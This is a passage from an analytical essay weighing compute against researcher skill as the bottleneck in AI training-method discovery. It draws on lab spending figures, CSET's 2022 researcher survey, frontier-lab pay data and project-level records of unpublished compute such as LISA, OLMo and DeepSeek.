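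Peter Gostev of Arena AI wrote that "any new capability breakthrough probably came from throwing more compute at it", according to Axios. Evidence from inside Anthropic fits this claim poorly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks with clear instructions, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI explained the change. Compute still matters, because AI agents also run on chips and the experiments they launch need more of them.

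Compute was a smaller theme two years earlier, when Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, mainly about which parts of their work AI could take over. Two stressed the importance of organising large training jobs, which includes dividing up the available chips. Owen listed the compute needed to run AI agents as one thing that might hold automation back. The interviewees spent relatively little time choosing research directions, but Owen considered that work crucial to a project's productivity.

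### What the rest of the money buys

Only part of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside its final runs went to looking for methods. If all of it had, it would be strong evidence for this view. Among the other uses, Denain and Wu mention synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to train on, and models that a company trains but never releases. Generating synthetic data with a recipe that already works is closer to production than to research. Developers also use compute on reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that regulators often leave this kind of work out of their totals.

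Denain and Wu count the post-training of a released model as part of its final run, so the remainder includes only the post-training of trial versions and unreleased models. Some of the remainder also goes to research with other aims. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, and Business Today reported that about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work during one week in July 2026.

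No company has published the share that goes to testing new methods. If only half of OpenAI's remainder went to such tests, the company spent $2.3 billion on them in a single year, about 800 times the cost of repeating everything in Barnett's catalogue. The two figures would match only if less than 0.1 per cent of the remainder went to testing new methods. The gap is partly due to unpublished trials and to the larger models that OpenAI tests.

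### Dollars and operations

Final runs also account for a larger share of a company's FLOP than of its spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Denain and Wu don't estimate the size of this effect, but if chips ran half as efficiently during experiments as in final runs, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the FLOP at OpenAI, 22 per cent at Z.ai and 37 per cent at MiniMax.

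Final runs would make up half of OpenAI's FLOP only if its chips were more than nine times as efficient in them as in other work, which is hard to believe. At MiniMax a factor of 3.4 would be enough. That could happen if utilisation fell from 30 per cent in final runs to 9 per cent elsewhere, and 9 per cent is plausible for work that resembles reinforcement learning. The claim that most FLOP goes outside final runs is therefore safe for OpenAI but doubtful for MiniMax. Dollars are arguably the better measure of what discovery costs, though, because a company pays for idle chips too.

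### Choosing to spend and needing to spend

A more serious objection is that the figures show what companies chose to spend, which may be more than discovery requires. A company with $5 billion of compute will keep running experiments until another no longer seems worth the compute. With a fifth of that budget, it would economise on compute, as Barnett expects researchers short of chips to do, and it might find most of the same methods, but later.

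These companies have strong reasons to move quickly. OpenAI was trying to release GPT-5 before its rivals pulled further ahead, and running many experiments in parallel saves time. Billions of dollars may therefore be the cost of finding methods first, rather than the cost of finding them at all. An organisation without competitors would have less reason to spend that much.

Large budgets may discourage some kinds of discovery. Epoch AI suggests in an essay that frontier labs may stick to proven recipes because a failed gamble costs much more on a run many times larger. A shortage of chips, by contrast, pushes companies toward risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. The essay's examples include DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning procedure.

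The essay nevertheless concludes that labs with more compute probably find new methods at least as fast as labs with less, partly because they also attract the best researchers, often by hiring them away from other companies. This weakens the evidence from past discoveries, because a lab with the most chips and the strongest staff would produce many methods even if only the staff mattered.

### The follower's discount

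Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. Denain and Wu describe several ways this could happen. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, and competitors can study a leading model's behaviour or train on its answers. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. If followers need far fewer experiments, they should devote a bigger share of their development compute to final runs.

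MiniMax fits the prediction, with 22.6 per cent against OpenAI's 9.6 per cent. It also had unusual access to a leading lab's work, if Anthropic is right that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai, at 12.3 per cent, does not clearly fit, although its budget was only about one twenty-third of OpenAI's.

Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. (This somewhat understates the true share, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.) Estimates for three companies, with margins this wide, can't establish a discount or rule one out. The share is also an imperfect test, because a follower that saves money on one experiment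 can spend it on another.

Individual cases give better evidence that following a leader takes less compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, led its field when a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its details. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was also less accurate, scoring about 80 against AlphaFold 2's 90 on a standard measure. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as much.

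However, these cases compare final runs, while copying is supposed to save money on experiments. For every dollar spent on final training, MiniMax still spent $3.40 on other development work, and Z.ai spent $7.10. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying had not removed the need for experiments, though some of that money went on synthetic data and unreleased models. Followers also lose time because they have to train a new model after they learn of a method. The leaders can also copy followers in return.

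Training on the answers of a leading lab's model, loosely called distillation, gets around part of this problem. It can give a follower an ability for less compute, but without revealing the method that produced it or teaching the follower how to make the next advance. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which is less than the tenfold gap between the poorer labs and the richest. Smaller models also gain less of the ability. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6 and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has pointed out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower who wants that ability still has to build the training environments and pay for the runs.

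## The view that skilled people are the scarce resource

On the third view, people who are good at deciding what to run on the chips are scarcer than the chips. Finding a method takes an idea, the judgement to see that it is worth testing, and the engineering skill to test it properly. A government that accepted this view would spend money on training researchers and keeping foreign ones, and would expect less from subsidised computing or export controls.

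### What skill adds

Researchers with good judgement save compute, for example by guessing the right settings for a new architecture and skipping most of the search. Nobody guesses that well every time, but someone who needs half as many trials per idea can test twice as many ideas on the same chips.

Skilled engineers get more useful arithmetic out of each chip. Reflection AI reached 21 per cent of its chips' rated speed when it pretrained Beam. At 23 per cent, the same chips would have done nearly a tenth more in the same time.

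The cost of an idea is harder to estimate. Gated DeltaNet, a paper by three researchers, used roughly $4,400 of compute on its larger comparison. At $150 an hour each, three people cost that much in about ten hours. Alibaba adopted the method, and it could have paid for those experiments many times over, so a shortage of chips can't explain why it didn't find the method itself. One case doesn't show how often well-equipped teams miss good ideas, though. The broadest evidence comes from asking researchers what holds them back.

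### What researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers in the United States, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran in the spring and summer of 2022. CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and for 3,894 people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2 per cent if everyone on the two lists was invited. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities and 29 per cent in industry, mostly at companies with more than 500 employees.

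Each respondent thought of the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, against 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. This is the most quotable result but the weakest evidence, because respondents rated each factor separately and few people would say that their best work took no particular skill.

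Of the respondents, 52 per cent said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if the budget of their current project doubled. About a fifth would first buy compute, and about as many would first spend the money on data.

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects over the previous two years more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They had revised projects about equally often for lack of compute and lack of researchers, and 76 per cent had revised a project for lack of compute at least sometimes. A shortage of compute seems to shrink projects more often than it stops them. That may be acceptable in many parts of AI, but a smaller experiment can give the wrong result for a method whose value depends on scale.

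Academics and people in industry differed little. Academics had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project, but they reported a similar number of GPU-hours and were not significantly more worried about future access. They did say more often that their needs had grown faster than their access. Equal GPU-hours can also represent different amounts of compute, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. According to *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), an RTX 3090, a desktop chip common in universities, does 70 trillion operations per second, while the A100 data-centre chip does 310 trillion, so an hour on an A100 provides more than four times as much compute.

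CSET also asked what had driven AI progress as a whole over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed about each factor.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
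| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Among the expected drivers of progress over the next decade, better algorithms moved from last place to first, and more researchers came last. Half of the respondents would have spent extra money on people first, but only about a third strongly agreed that a larger field would drive progress. Both answers make sense if respondents lacked people with particular skills rather than people in general.

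### How far the answers apply to training methods

The answers predate both ChatGPT and the surge in compute since 2023. At the growth rate that Barnett measured, the compute behind a typical new method would have risen about 40-fold in the four years after the survey. No later survey seems to have repeated CSET's questions. The survey in *$100K or 100 Days*, from April 2024, covered the computing available to academics but not whether they were shorter of chips or talent.

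The respondents also worked across the whole of AI, including robotics and computer vision, so few of them can have been developing methods for the largest language models. Those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and the academics among them worried more than anyone else. Heavy users also changed their plans for lack of compute more often, and more of them would have spent extra money on compute before anything else. Gelles and colleagues say that compute currently constrains progress on large, general models, but they think the problem affects a small minority of researchers.

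Musser (2023), the lead author of CSET's report on the survey, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field and not "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible advice for a science ministry, but most of the money for training methods now goes to the anomalous models. The minority's answers are therefore the relevant ones here, and CSET had too few of them to draw firm conclusions.

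Researchers also adapt to the chips they have. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this never has to abandon a project for lack of chips, and would appear in the results as not limited by compute. The question about a doubled budget has a similar weakness. Among academics, 82 per cent used computers on their own premises, which their institutions had usually paid for already. If researchers can use those chips for free, they have good reason to spend new money on people.

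Finally, the respondents were judging their own importance. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the results, notes that CSET itself warned about self-interest in the researchers' predictions.

### The cost of a typical published project

A rough calculation gives some support to the researchers' view of their own work. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers on large models and surveyed 229 of their authors. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. A typical academic could also use four GPUs at one time in 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

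There are about 88 working days in 123 calendar days. Four people working eight hours a day would work about 2,800 hours in that time, which would cost about $420,000 at $150 an hour. Four chips running day and night for 123 days would use about 11,800 chip-hours, which would cost about $24,000 at $2 an hour. On these figures, the people cost nearly 18 times as much as the chips.

Both figures are upper bounds for a project of this size, because few people work full time on a single paper and chips sit idle while their users debug code or write. If all four contributors were students costing $30 an hour, labour would come to $84,000, or $42,000 if they also gave the project only half their time. Chips running without pause at $3.92 an hour, the median advertised rate in November 2026, would then cost slightly more than the people. That result depends on student pay, half-time work and constant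 chip use together, so labour is probably the larger cost in most projects like this.

However, only 13 per cent of these papers were about pretraining, and they used significantly more GPUs than the rest. The median method from 2024 in Barnett's catalogue used about $230,000 of compute in its published runs. Even if four people had worked on it full time for 123 days, their labour would have cost less than twice as much as that compute.

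### What frontier labs pay

Anthropic's share listing gives the most detailed recent figures on pay at a frontier lab. The company spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). That is about $107,000 a month for each of its 5,300 employees. The figure covers more than salary, as Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* points out. It includes bonuses, benefits and the employer's payroll contributions, and about two thirds of it is stock. The average also includes employees who do no research.

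Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Over the final twelve months, its workforce grew by about 170 per cent and its quarterly wage bill grew 3.5-fold. The cost per employee therefore rose by about 30 per cent, even though the company was hiring thousands of people.

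The evidence elsewhere is less complete. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that competition between companies such as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI has pushed annual packages for top specialists above $1 million. Kabir also reports that one researcher left Meta after a year, despite having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

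NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculated that, at $83 a share, Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee. The holdings are uneven, and at least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

### The wage bill and the bill for experiments

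Even with this pay, frontier developers spend more on chips than on people. In 2025, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Those compute figures include the cost of serving customers, whereas the table compares staff costs with development compute alone.

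| Company | Period | Development compute | All staff | Compute per dollar of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | $3.15 billion | $1.90 |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3.00 |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.50 |

Epoch AI collected the figures for the two Chinese companies from their listing documents. The figure for Anthropic's development compute is an estimate by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's staff cost is Teknófilo's nine-month total of $4.863 billion minus the third-quarter cost.

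Subtracting the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for final training runs, over slightly different periods, leaves about $110 million of development compute at MiniMax and about $160 million at Z.ai, still more than twice what each company paid its entire staff. If Anthropic's final runs took less than half of the total, as they did at the other companies, at least $3 billion went to experiments and other development. That is close to Anthropic's whole wage bill, of which researchers account for only part.

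The gap between the costs of staff and development compute at Anthropic is narrower than its accounts show, because of an accounting rule. Before its listing, Anthropic recorded no expense for its restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions. Had it listed on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for them at once, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Adding that to staff costs for the first half of the year brings them to about $6 billion, level with the estimate for development compute. This total probably overstates the half-year's cost, because the $2.9 billion is a cumulative charge.

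Some of the development compute also runs Claude on work that Anthropic's staff would otherwise do.

### What high pay is evidence of

This view is consistent with companies spending more on chips than on researchers. If good researchers are scarce, a company can't hire many more of them at any price, so it spends the rest of its money on chips. Defenders of the view can therefore cite both large pay packages and large chip bills as evidence.

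Chips are hard to buy, though this argument assumes otherwise. Anthropic buys its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 it also took on $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Because Anthropic pays a premium for chips as well as people, it is short of both.

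Researchers at large labs may also earn more partly because they direct more compute. If a researcher's judgement prevents one failed experiment in five, it saves $4,800 on the typical published project, which uses $24,000 of chip time. For someone who directs $20 million of experiments a year, the same judgement saves $4 million, and an employer could sensibly pay millions to get it. Anthropic's development compute in the first half of 2026 came to at least $1.1 million for every person it employed in September, and much more for every researcher. High pay at these labs shows that skill is valuable alongside a great deal of compute, but not that skill could replace compute. Economists' estimates of how easily it could do so conflict.

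The $44 million average is even weaker evidence. Employees can buy shares through their options at an average price of $2.91, so most of the value comes from the rise in the company's worth since they received them, and Anthropic did not have to offer anybody $44 million to join. Some of what rivals offer experienced staff may also be payment for knowledge of another company's unpublished methods rather than for the ability to find new ones.

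Comparisons between countries suggest that talent alone isn't enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies access to compute as a main driver of the divide in AI research and development, and the concentration of talent as a contributing factor. India's concentration of skilled AI workers has grown by 263 per cent since 2016, yet companies in countries with strong digital infrastructure and access to compute still lead in developing notable general-purpose models. India is an imperfect test, because a count of skilled workers doesn't show how many could run research at the frontier, and the United States remains the top destination for AI talent.

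Engineering is the skill whose scarcity is most likely to change. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and in the third quarter the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic nevertheless almost tripled its workforce over the year to September, so it still had work for people. Its revenue grew far faster over the same year, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports, and many of the new employees may sell and support the product rather than look for better ways to train it.

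## How much unpublished work lies behind a published method

Barnett's estimate of about $2.8 million for the experiments behind 36 methods covers only the runs that appear in the papers. People who think discovery takes modest resources treat those runs as a fair guide to the cost, while people who think it takes a leading lab's resources reply that inventors run far more than they publish. Barnett grants that the unpublished part may be large and suggests interviewing researchers to find out how it compares with the published part. A few teams have since reported the compute used by their whole projects, and one older account dates from 2019. In these accounts, the whole project took between 1.5 and 2,000 times as much compute as its final or published runs.

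### A project with every job on record

LISA, or Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention, is a model that labels the words of a sentence with their parts of speech, grammatical links and roles in the action. The paper introducing it won a best-paper award in 2018 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of every training job in the LISA project.

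Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, which cost between $52 and $175 at the cloud prices of the time. Tuning it for a new dataset took about 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. The whole project took 4,789 jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours over 172 days, equivalent to running about 58 GPUs continuously. That was about 2,000 times the compute of one training run, and renting the GPUs would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000.

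LISA's jobs belonged to 123 grid searches, which averaged 39 jobs each. A grid search trains one model for every combination of the settings being compared, so testing three values for each of three settings takes 27 runs, and adding a fourth setting with three values raises that to 81. A typical job ran for about 50 hours, while the shortest crashed after three minutes and the longest lasted nine days.

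The factor of 2,000 overstates the ratio of all work to published work, because a paper reports more than one run, usually comparing several variants and some rival models. Strubell and colleagues don't say how many hours LISA's published comparisons took. The factor is 83 if measured against one round of tuning.

### What DeepSeek's prices leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, or 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. According to the report, this total excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", so it covers one training run with V3's methods but not the work of finding them.

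Outsiders can only set a lower limit on the compute used beyond the final run. The published experiments behind the five DeepSeek methods in Barnett's catalogue took about 500,000 chip-hours, so the whole project took at least 1.2 times as much compute as the final run. The report gives no basis for an upper limit.

The published cost of R1, the reasoning model that followed, covers even less of the work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 to producing worked examples for fine-tuning, and 41,000 to R1 itself. The list omits DeepSeek's earlier trials of the procedure on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips, and the six smaller models the team distilled from R1.

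The largest omission from the 147,000 hours is the pretraining of V3, the model from which R1 was trained. Including it multiplies the total by 19. R1's cost can therefore reasonably be given as $82,000 for its own training run, $294,000 for the listed work, or $5.6 million with the base model, but none of these figures includes the cost of failed ideas.

### The Allen Institute's accounts

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the data and code of its OLMo language models along with the models themselves. Its researchers have also published the fullest accounts of the resources used in model development. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the power draw of their chips at sub-second intervals while building models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Their 813 development runs tested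 ways to stabilise training, compared data mixtures and fitted scaling rules. These runs used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, about half the 913 used to train the models themselves.

Development's share is higher in GPU-hours than in energy, because chips drew less power per hour during development. Development took 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, so the whole project used 1.7 times as many as the training runs. Both ratios slightly understate the unpublished work, because the training total includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development raises the energy ratio from 1.5 to about 1.7.

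*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the newer Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours in all, 5.6 times the 1.49 million used for its final runs. At $2 an hour, that is $16.7 million for the whole project and $3 million for the final runs. Olmo 3's final runs took about half as many GPU-hours as V3's, but the whole project took three times as many as V3's final runs. The total leaves out 4.9 million hours on the Frontier supercomputer, where the team generated synthetic training data on AMD chips whose hours are not directly comparable. Including that data generation, the project used 6.3 times as much energy as the final runs.

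In the Olmo 3 paper, Morrison and colleagues say that development's share of total compute rose from about 50 per cent to 82 per cent. The earlier paper's figures put the starting share lower, at 33 per cent of energy or 41 per cent of GPU-hours, so the rise was larger than the 50 per cent figure implies.

They attribute the rise to the number of stages. A model that needs only pretraining has one big cycle of trials, while Olmo 3 had at least six, for tasks such as choosing data for a short second phase of pretraining and designing rewards for reinforcement learning. The stages after pretraining take little compute to run once but far more to develop. Work on the second phase and its data mixtures took 2.48 million hours, 40 times as many as the final runs for that phase, and work on reinforcement learning took 12 times as many as its final runs. Extra stages can't explain the whole rise,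 because work on pretraining alone took 3.2 times as much compute as its final runs, nearly double the ratio for the earlier models.

Much of this work consisted of combining known methods, so it shows developers what building a model takes. Estimating the cost of finding one new method requires records from the people who proposed it.

### Papers that give both figures

Some recent papers report the compute used for the whole project as well as for the published runs. The most relevant is *DeepLoop* (2026), on Transformers that pass text through the same layers several times. Each reuse adds to the effect of a change in those layers, which can make training unstable. *DeepLoop* derives a one-line change that raises the exponent in an existing rule for scaling the layers from ¼ to ½. The published runs took about 3,700 GPU-hours and the unpublished ones about 7,000 more, so the project used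 2.9 times the published compute. The whole project would cost about $21,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Papers on other kinds of machine learning give ratios above and below that. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) reports 200 GPU-hours for the published experiments and roughly 300 for the whole project, a ratio of 1.5. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), on reinforcement learning, gives a range of 1.5 to 2. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which needed only ordinary processors, reports 34 days of computing for the published experiments and another 28 for preliminary and failed ones, a ratio of 1.8.

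*IADR* (2026), on a neural network that simulates moving surfaces, is the outlier. Its published runs took 284 GPU-hours, but the whole project took more than 2,900. The new model took only 16 of the 284 hours, because the team also trained 14 other models. The unpublished hours went to architecture searches, failed runs, and the repeated baseline tuning that a fair comparison requires.

These five projects are a poor sample because they are all small and their teams chose to report a number. Teams with the messiest records may be the least willing or able to do so.

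### Why the ratios differ

| Project | Point of comparison | GPU-hours | Whole project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | One training run | 120 | 239,942 | 2,000 |
| LISA | One round of tuning | 2,880 | 239,942 | 83 |
| *IADR* | Published runs | 284 | Over 2,900 | Over 10 |
| Olmo 3 | Final runs | 1.49 million | 8.34 million | 5.6 |
| *DeepLoop* | Published runs | 3,700 | 10,700 | 2.9 |
| Earlier OLMo models | Training runs | 0.97 million | 1.65 million | 1.7 |
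| DeepSeek-V3 | Final run | 2.79 million | Undisclosed | At least 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Listed training | 147,000 | Undisclosed | At least 19 with the base model |

The GPU-hours come from chips of very different speeds, but each ratio compares a project with itself.

Part of the spread comes from the point of comparison. Beyond that, the ratio depends on how many trials a team runs and how large they are. If a team makes N trial runs, and the average trial uses a fraction s of the compute of the final run, then

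project compute ÷ final-run compute = 1 + N × s

LISA had about 4,800 trials, which averaged 42 per cent of a full run each and so added up to about 2,000 full runs. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had 156 development runs, which on average used about 1/310 as much electricity as the final run. Development and the final run together used about 1.5 times as much electricity as the final run alone. If the development runs had been as large relative to the final run as LISA's trials were, they would have used about 65 times as much electricity as the final run.

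Developers of a small model can test at nearly full size, and they do so thousands of times. Developers of a large model have to test at a smaller scale, which lowers the ratio even if they try just as many ideas. They also risk a method behaving differently at full size. Olmo 3's later stages have high ratios for the same reason small models do. A full-size trial of these stages takes little compute compared with pretraining, so the team could run dozens.

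The number of trials depends on how many ideas fail and how much tuning each idea gets, and none of the records separates the two. LISA's logs give the number of searches but not the number of ideas, so nobody can tell whether the project tried 100 ideas briefly or ten thoroughly. The difference matters for judging how scarce skill is, because better judgement would have prevented failed ideas, while careful tuning might have needed the same runs whoever was in charge.

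### What the ratios do to Barnett's totals

Only the ratios for published runs apply to Barnett's figures, and they range from 1.5 to a little over 10. Multiplying the cost of the whole catalogue by 10 gives $28 million, under 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on development outside its final runs in 2024. The median method would cost $22,000 instead of $2,200. Unpublished work would have to be about 1,600 times as large as the published work to match OpenAI's budget, and only the comparison of LISA with a single training run gives a ratio that large.

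Barnett's finding about compute caps also holds after a moderate correction for unpublished compute. An allowance of 10²¹ FLOP a month comes to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP a year, and 25 of the 36 methods fit within that based on their published compute. At least 21 would still fit if every project had used six times its published compute.

Correcting for unpublished work matters more for recent methods. The median method from 2024 used about $230,000 of published compute. At DeepLoop's ratio of total to published compute, the whole project would cost about $670,000, and at IADR's, more than $2.3 million. A university group might raise $230,000 for one ambitious project, but few could raise $2.3 million.

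All of this assumes that ratios from small projects hold for large ones. Nobody has published a complete record for a method that a frontier lab developed on thousands of chips. The formula suggests that the ratio should fall as the published runs get bigger, but Olmo 3 is a reason not to rely on that.

### Why a lab's budget share cannot scale up a paper

The share of compute that final runs take in the company accounts is a poor basis for estimating the unpublished work behind a method. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute, but that doesn't mean a method takes ten times the compute reported in its paper. The tenth covers the runs that produced the lab's models, and a paper on a method usually has no such run. Its published compute went to experiments, which belong in the other nine tenths.

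The share of a lab's spending that goes to testing ideas also depends on the cost of its final training run. Suppose a lab spends $10 million testing 20 ideas and then $1 million training its model. Testing accounts for about 91% of the total. If the lab spends $10 million on the final run instead, that share falls to 50%, though each idea still cost an average of $500,000 to test.

A lab could estimate what it costs to discover a method by dividing all its spending on experiments by the number of methods it kept. If it spent $500,000 on each of 20 ideas and four worked, each success cost $2.5 million, of which $2 million paid for failures. Outsiders can't calculate this figure because they don't know how many ideas any lab tries or keeps, and much of the money spent outside final training runs buys other things, such as synthetic data.

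Morrison and colleagues compare their figure of 82 per cent for Olmo 3 with the 77 to 90 per cent that Denain and Wu estimated for three companies. The agreement with the company accounts is weaker than it looks because those totals include the generation of synthetic data and the 82 per cent does not.

### Who is charged for earlier work

The ratios so far leave out work done before each project began. DeepSeek's researchers describe two of V3's main components, multi-head latent attention and a design that splits a layer into many small specialised parts, as already "thoroughly validated" in V2. V3's price does not include that work. DeepLoop likewise corrects a rule that another team found, and LISA builds on the Transformer.

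If each method's cost included all the earlier work it builds on, shared work such as byte-pair encoding would be counted once for every method that uses it. DeepSeek's R1 began from V3's pretrained version, and V3's post-training used answers from a model in the R1 series. Adding the two models' costs on this basis would count V3's pretraining twice.

If the cost of an old method were divided among the methods built on it, the calculated cost of a finished project would fall every time someone published another such method.

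The right answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a rival with few chips can find the next method should count only the cost of the new project, because the rival can read earlier papers for free. Someone who wants to know the total cost of the field's progress should count each project once and add up the costs. Barnett's total does this for published work, counting each paper once.

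The logs of a successful project can leave out much of what the field spent looking for a method. Suppose ten teams each spend $50,000 on different replacements for standard attention, and developers adopt one. The successful team's complete logs would show $50,000, but the field spent $500,000. The method might have been found just as soon without the other nine attempts, or their published failures may have guided the successful team. One project's logs aren't enough to tell which happened.

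### Tests that the adopter pays for

Whoever adopts a method often pays to test it at scale, as DeepSeek did with fill-in-the-middle training. Barnett notes that only some of the catalogued papers include large tests. For V3, DeepSeek also tested a method that several groups had proposed, training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This saves memory and time but makes the arithmetic less precise. DeepSeek's researchers compared the two and then used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training, which they describe as the first validation of the method on an extremely large model.

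The cost of such a test is hard to define. DeepSeek would have trained V3 anyway, so the compute in the final run was not an extra expense. For the test, DeepSeek added a comparison beforehand and risked losing weeks of work on 2,048 chips, though the run finished without a rollback to an earlier state. An inventor who was not already planning to train a model would have to pay for the whole run to learn the same thing.

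Adopters also repeat one another's tests. If five companies each check a method before using it, four of the checks are adoption costs, because the first had already shown that the method worked. Companies have to repeat these tests when others keep their results private. The first large test counts toward discovery instead, because Barnett's catalogue includes only methods that developers used or that inspired a change to their models, and most of its entries would not be there if nobody had run a large test.

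### Logs and disclosure rules

Researchers could measure much of this unpublished work from complete logs. Systems that allocate chips among users already record when each job starts and ends, which is how Strubell and colleagues could reconstruct LISA's history. If researchers also labeled each job with the idea it tested and whether it failed, tuned a setting or appears in the paper, anyone could separate the computing time used on bad ideas from the time used on careful work.

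Even careful teams find it difficult to account for all the compute behind a method. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), on training looped language models, lists 577 GPU-hours across 413 recorded intervals, including pilots and checks, but notes that its accounting of the whole project is incomplete. A later round of 36 runs used another 624 GPU-hours, more than the original total.

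Conferences could ask for less and still learn a lot. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has authors state in a checklist "whether the full research project required more compute than the experiments reported", but a bare yes is enough. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) acknowledges preliminary and discarded runs but gives no figure for them. Papers disclose less outside the checklist. *Search From the Start* (2026), on a new way to pretrain language models, reports about 2,560 GPU-hours for its main runs, excluding even the ablations.

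Hao and colleagues found that only 16.5 per cent of papers on large models gave the number of GPUs used, and that 46 per cent of the authors they could check had used more GPUs than they reported. Conferences that require such details had higher reporting rates, so rules do seem to make a difference. Morrison and colleagues want developers to report the cost of every stage or, at minimum, the cost of development as a multiple of the final run's. For a paper about a method, the equivalent would be the project's total GPU-hours divided by the published GPU-hours, with the chip named.

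A conference rule would apply to the small and medium-sized projects, where the known ratios are modest. The dispute is mostly about methods that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never publish, and only those companies have the logs.

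## Whether methods found on small models work on large ones

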